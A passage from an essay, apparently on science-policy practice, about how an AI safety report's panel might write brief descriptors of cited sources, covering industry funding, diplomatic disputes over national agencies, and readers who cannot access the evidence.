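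This worry is realistic, since the physicians marked down rigorous drug trials that companies had funded. But a descriptor can also include reasons to trust a company. The draft's endnote includes two, that Anthropic hired outside participants and that Deloitte graded their plans. Readers can also see from the summary statement that no other study in the passage found a large effect, so they know what they would lose by ignoring Anthropic's.

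A panel can further reduce the stigma by describing every important source instead of marking only industry work, as the asterisk does. In the draft, the descriptor for RAND's study is as critical as Anthropic's.

This matters because research by outsiders may also depend on companies. No listed author on the laboratory trial worked for an AI developer, so it would have no asterisk. But Hong and colleagues thank staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with the trial's design and operations.

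The descriptor for that trial is true but may be unfair, because readers might think that the Frontier Model Forum could have blocked an unwelcome result. The Forum had only one representative on an advisory board with several experts, and the board's job included judging whether publication would be dangerous. The funders had no authority over how the researchers designed or ran the trial. If there is no room for this explanation, the panel should mention only the funding.

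### Quarrels over national companies and agencies

A descriptor can become a diplomatic problem on an international panel. The advisers to the International AI Safety Report include nominees of China, India, the United Kingdom and the European Union. They might object to an unflattering description of a company or agency from home, or press for a harsher description of one from a rival country.

The 2025 public threat assessment by ODNI, which Bengio and colleagues cite on cyberattacks, would be hard to describe. One adviser might want to call it "an authoritative intelligence assessment" and another "a statement by a government with an interest in blaming its rivals". The panel could avoid both descriptions by writing, "This is the public version of a US intelligence assessment. ODNI's rules call for removing the sources before publication." Anyone can check both sentences, and readers would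 learn from them why they can't verify the assessment's claims.

The panel could avoid many such arguments by answering the same questions about every source and leaving out adjectives such as "reliable" or "biased". It could also show each descriptor to the organization it describes, correct any factual errors and refuse other changes. Some people would still disagree about which facts belong in 25 words. The International AI Safety Report's writers could settle these disagreements themselves, because the national advisers give only technical feedback. A body whose member governments must agree on the text would find this much harder, and might end up with descriptors too bland to be useful.

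### Readers who cannot open the source

Intelligence officials can often check a descriptor against its source. In ICD 206, ODNI told the agencies to adopt a system that gives each reader electronic access to cited material. A member of the public who doubts a descriptor may find only a paywall or a summary. Copying a practice designed for readers with better access might therefore seem unwise.

In the passage on biological weapons, the main problem is that readers can't see some of the evidence behind the sources. Anthropic, RAND and OpenAI have all put their accounts online, but four of OpenAI's five tasks, for example, are unavailable, as are the results that Anthropic considers too sensitive to publish. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, published their plans for the trial and the code for their analysis. A few words in the descriptor about what is missing would save readers from searching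 for it.

Readers who can't examine the evidence have more need of a good description and are less able to notice a bad one, so the panel should have someone other than the writer check each descriptor against the source. For unpublished results, the checker may need outside help. Anthropic shares its complete assessment with its external testing partners, and a panel could ask one of them whether the descriptor is fair, if the partner's agreement with the company allows it to answer.
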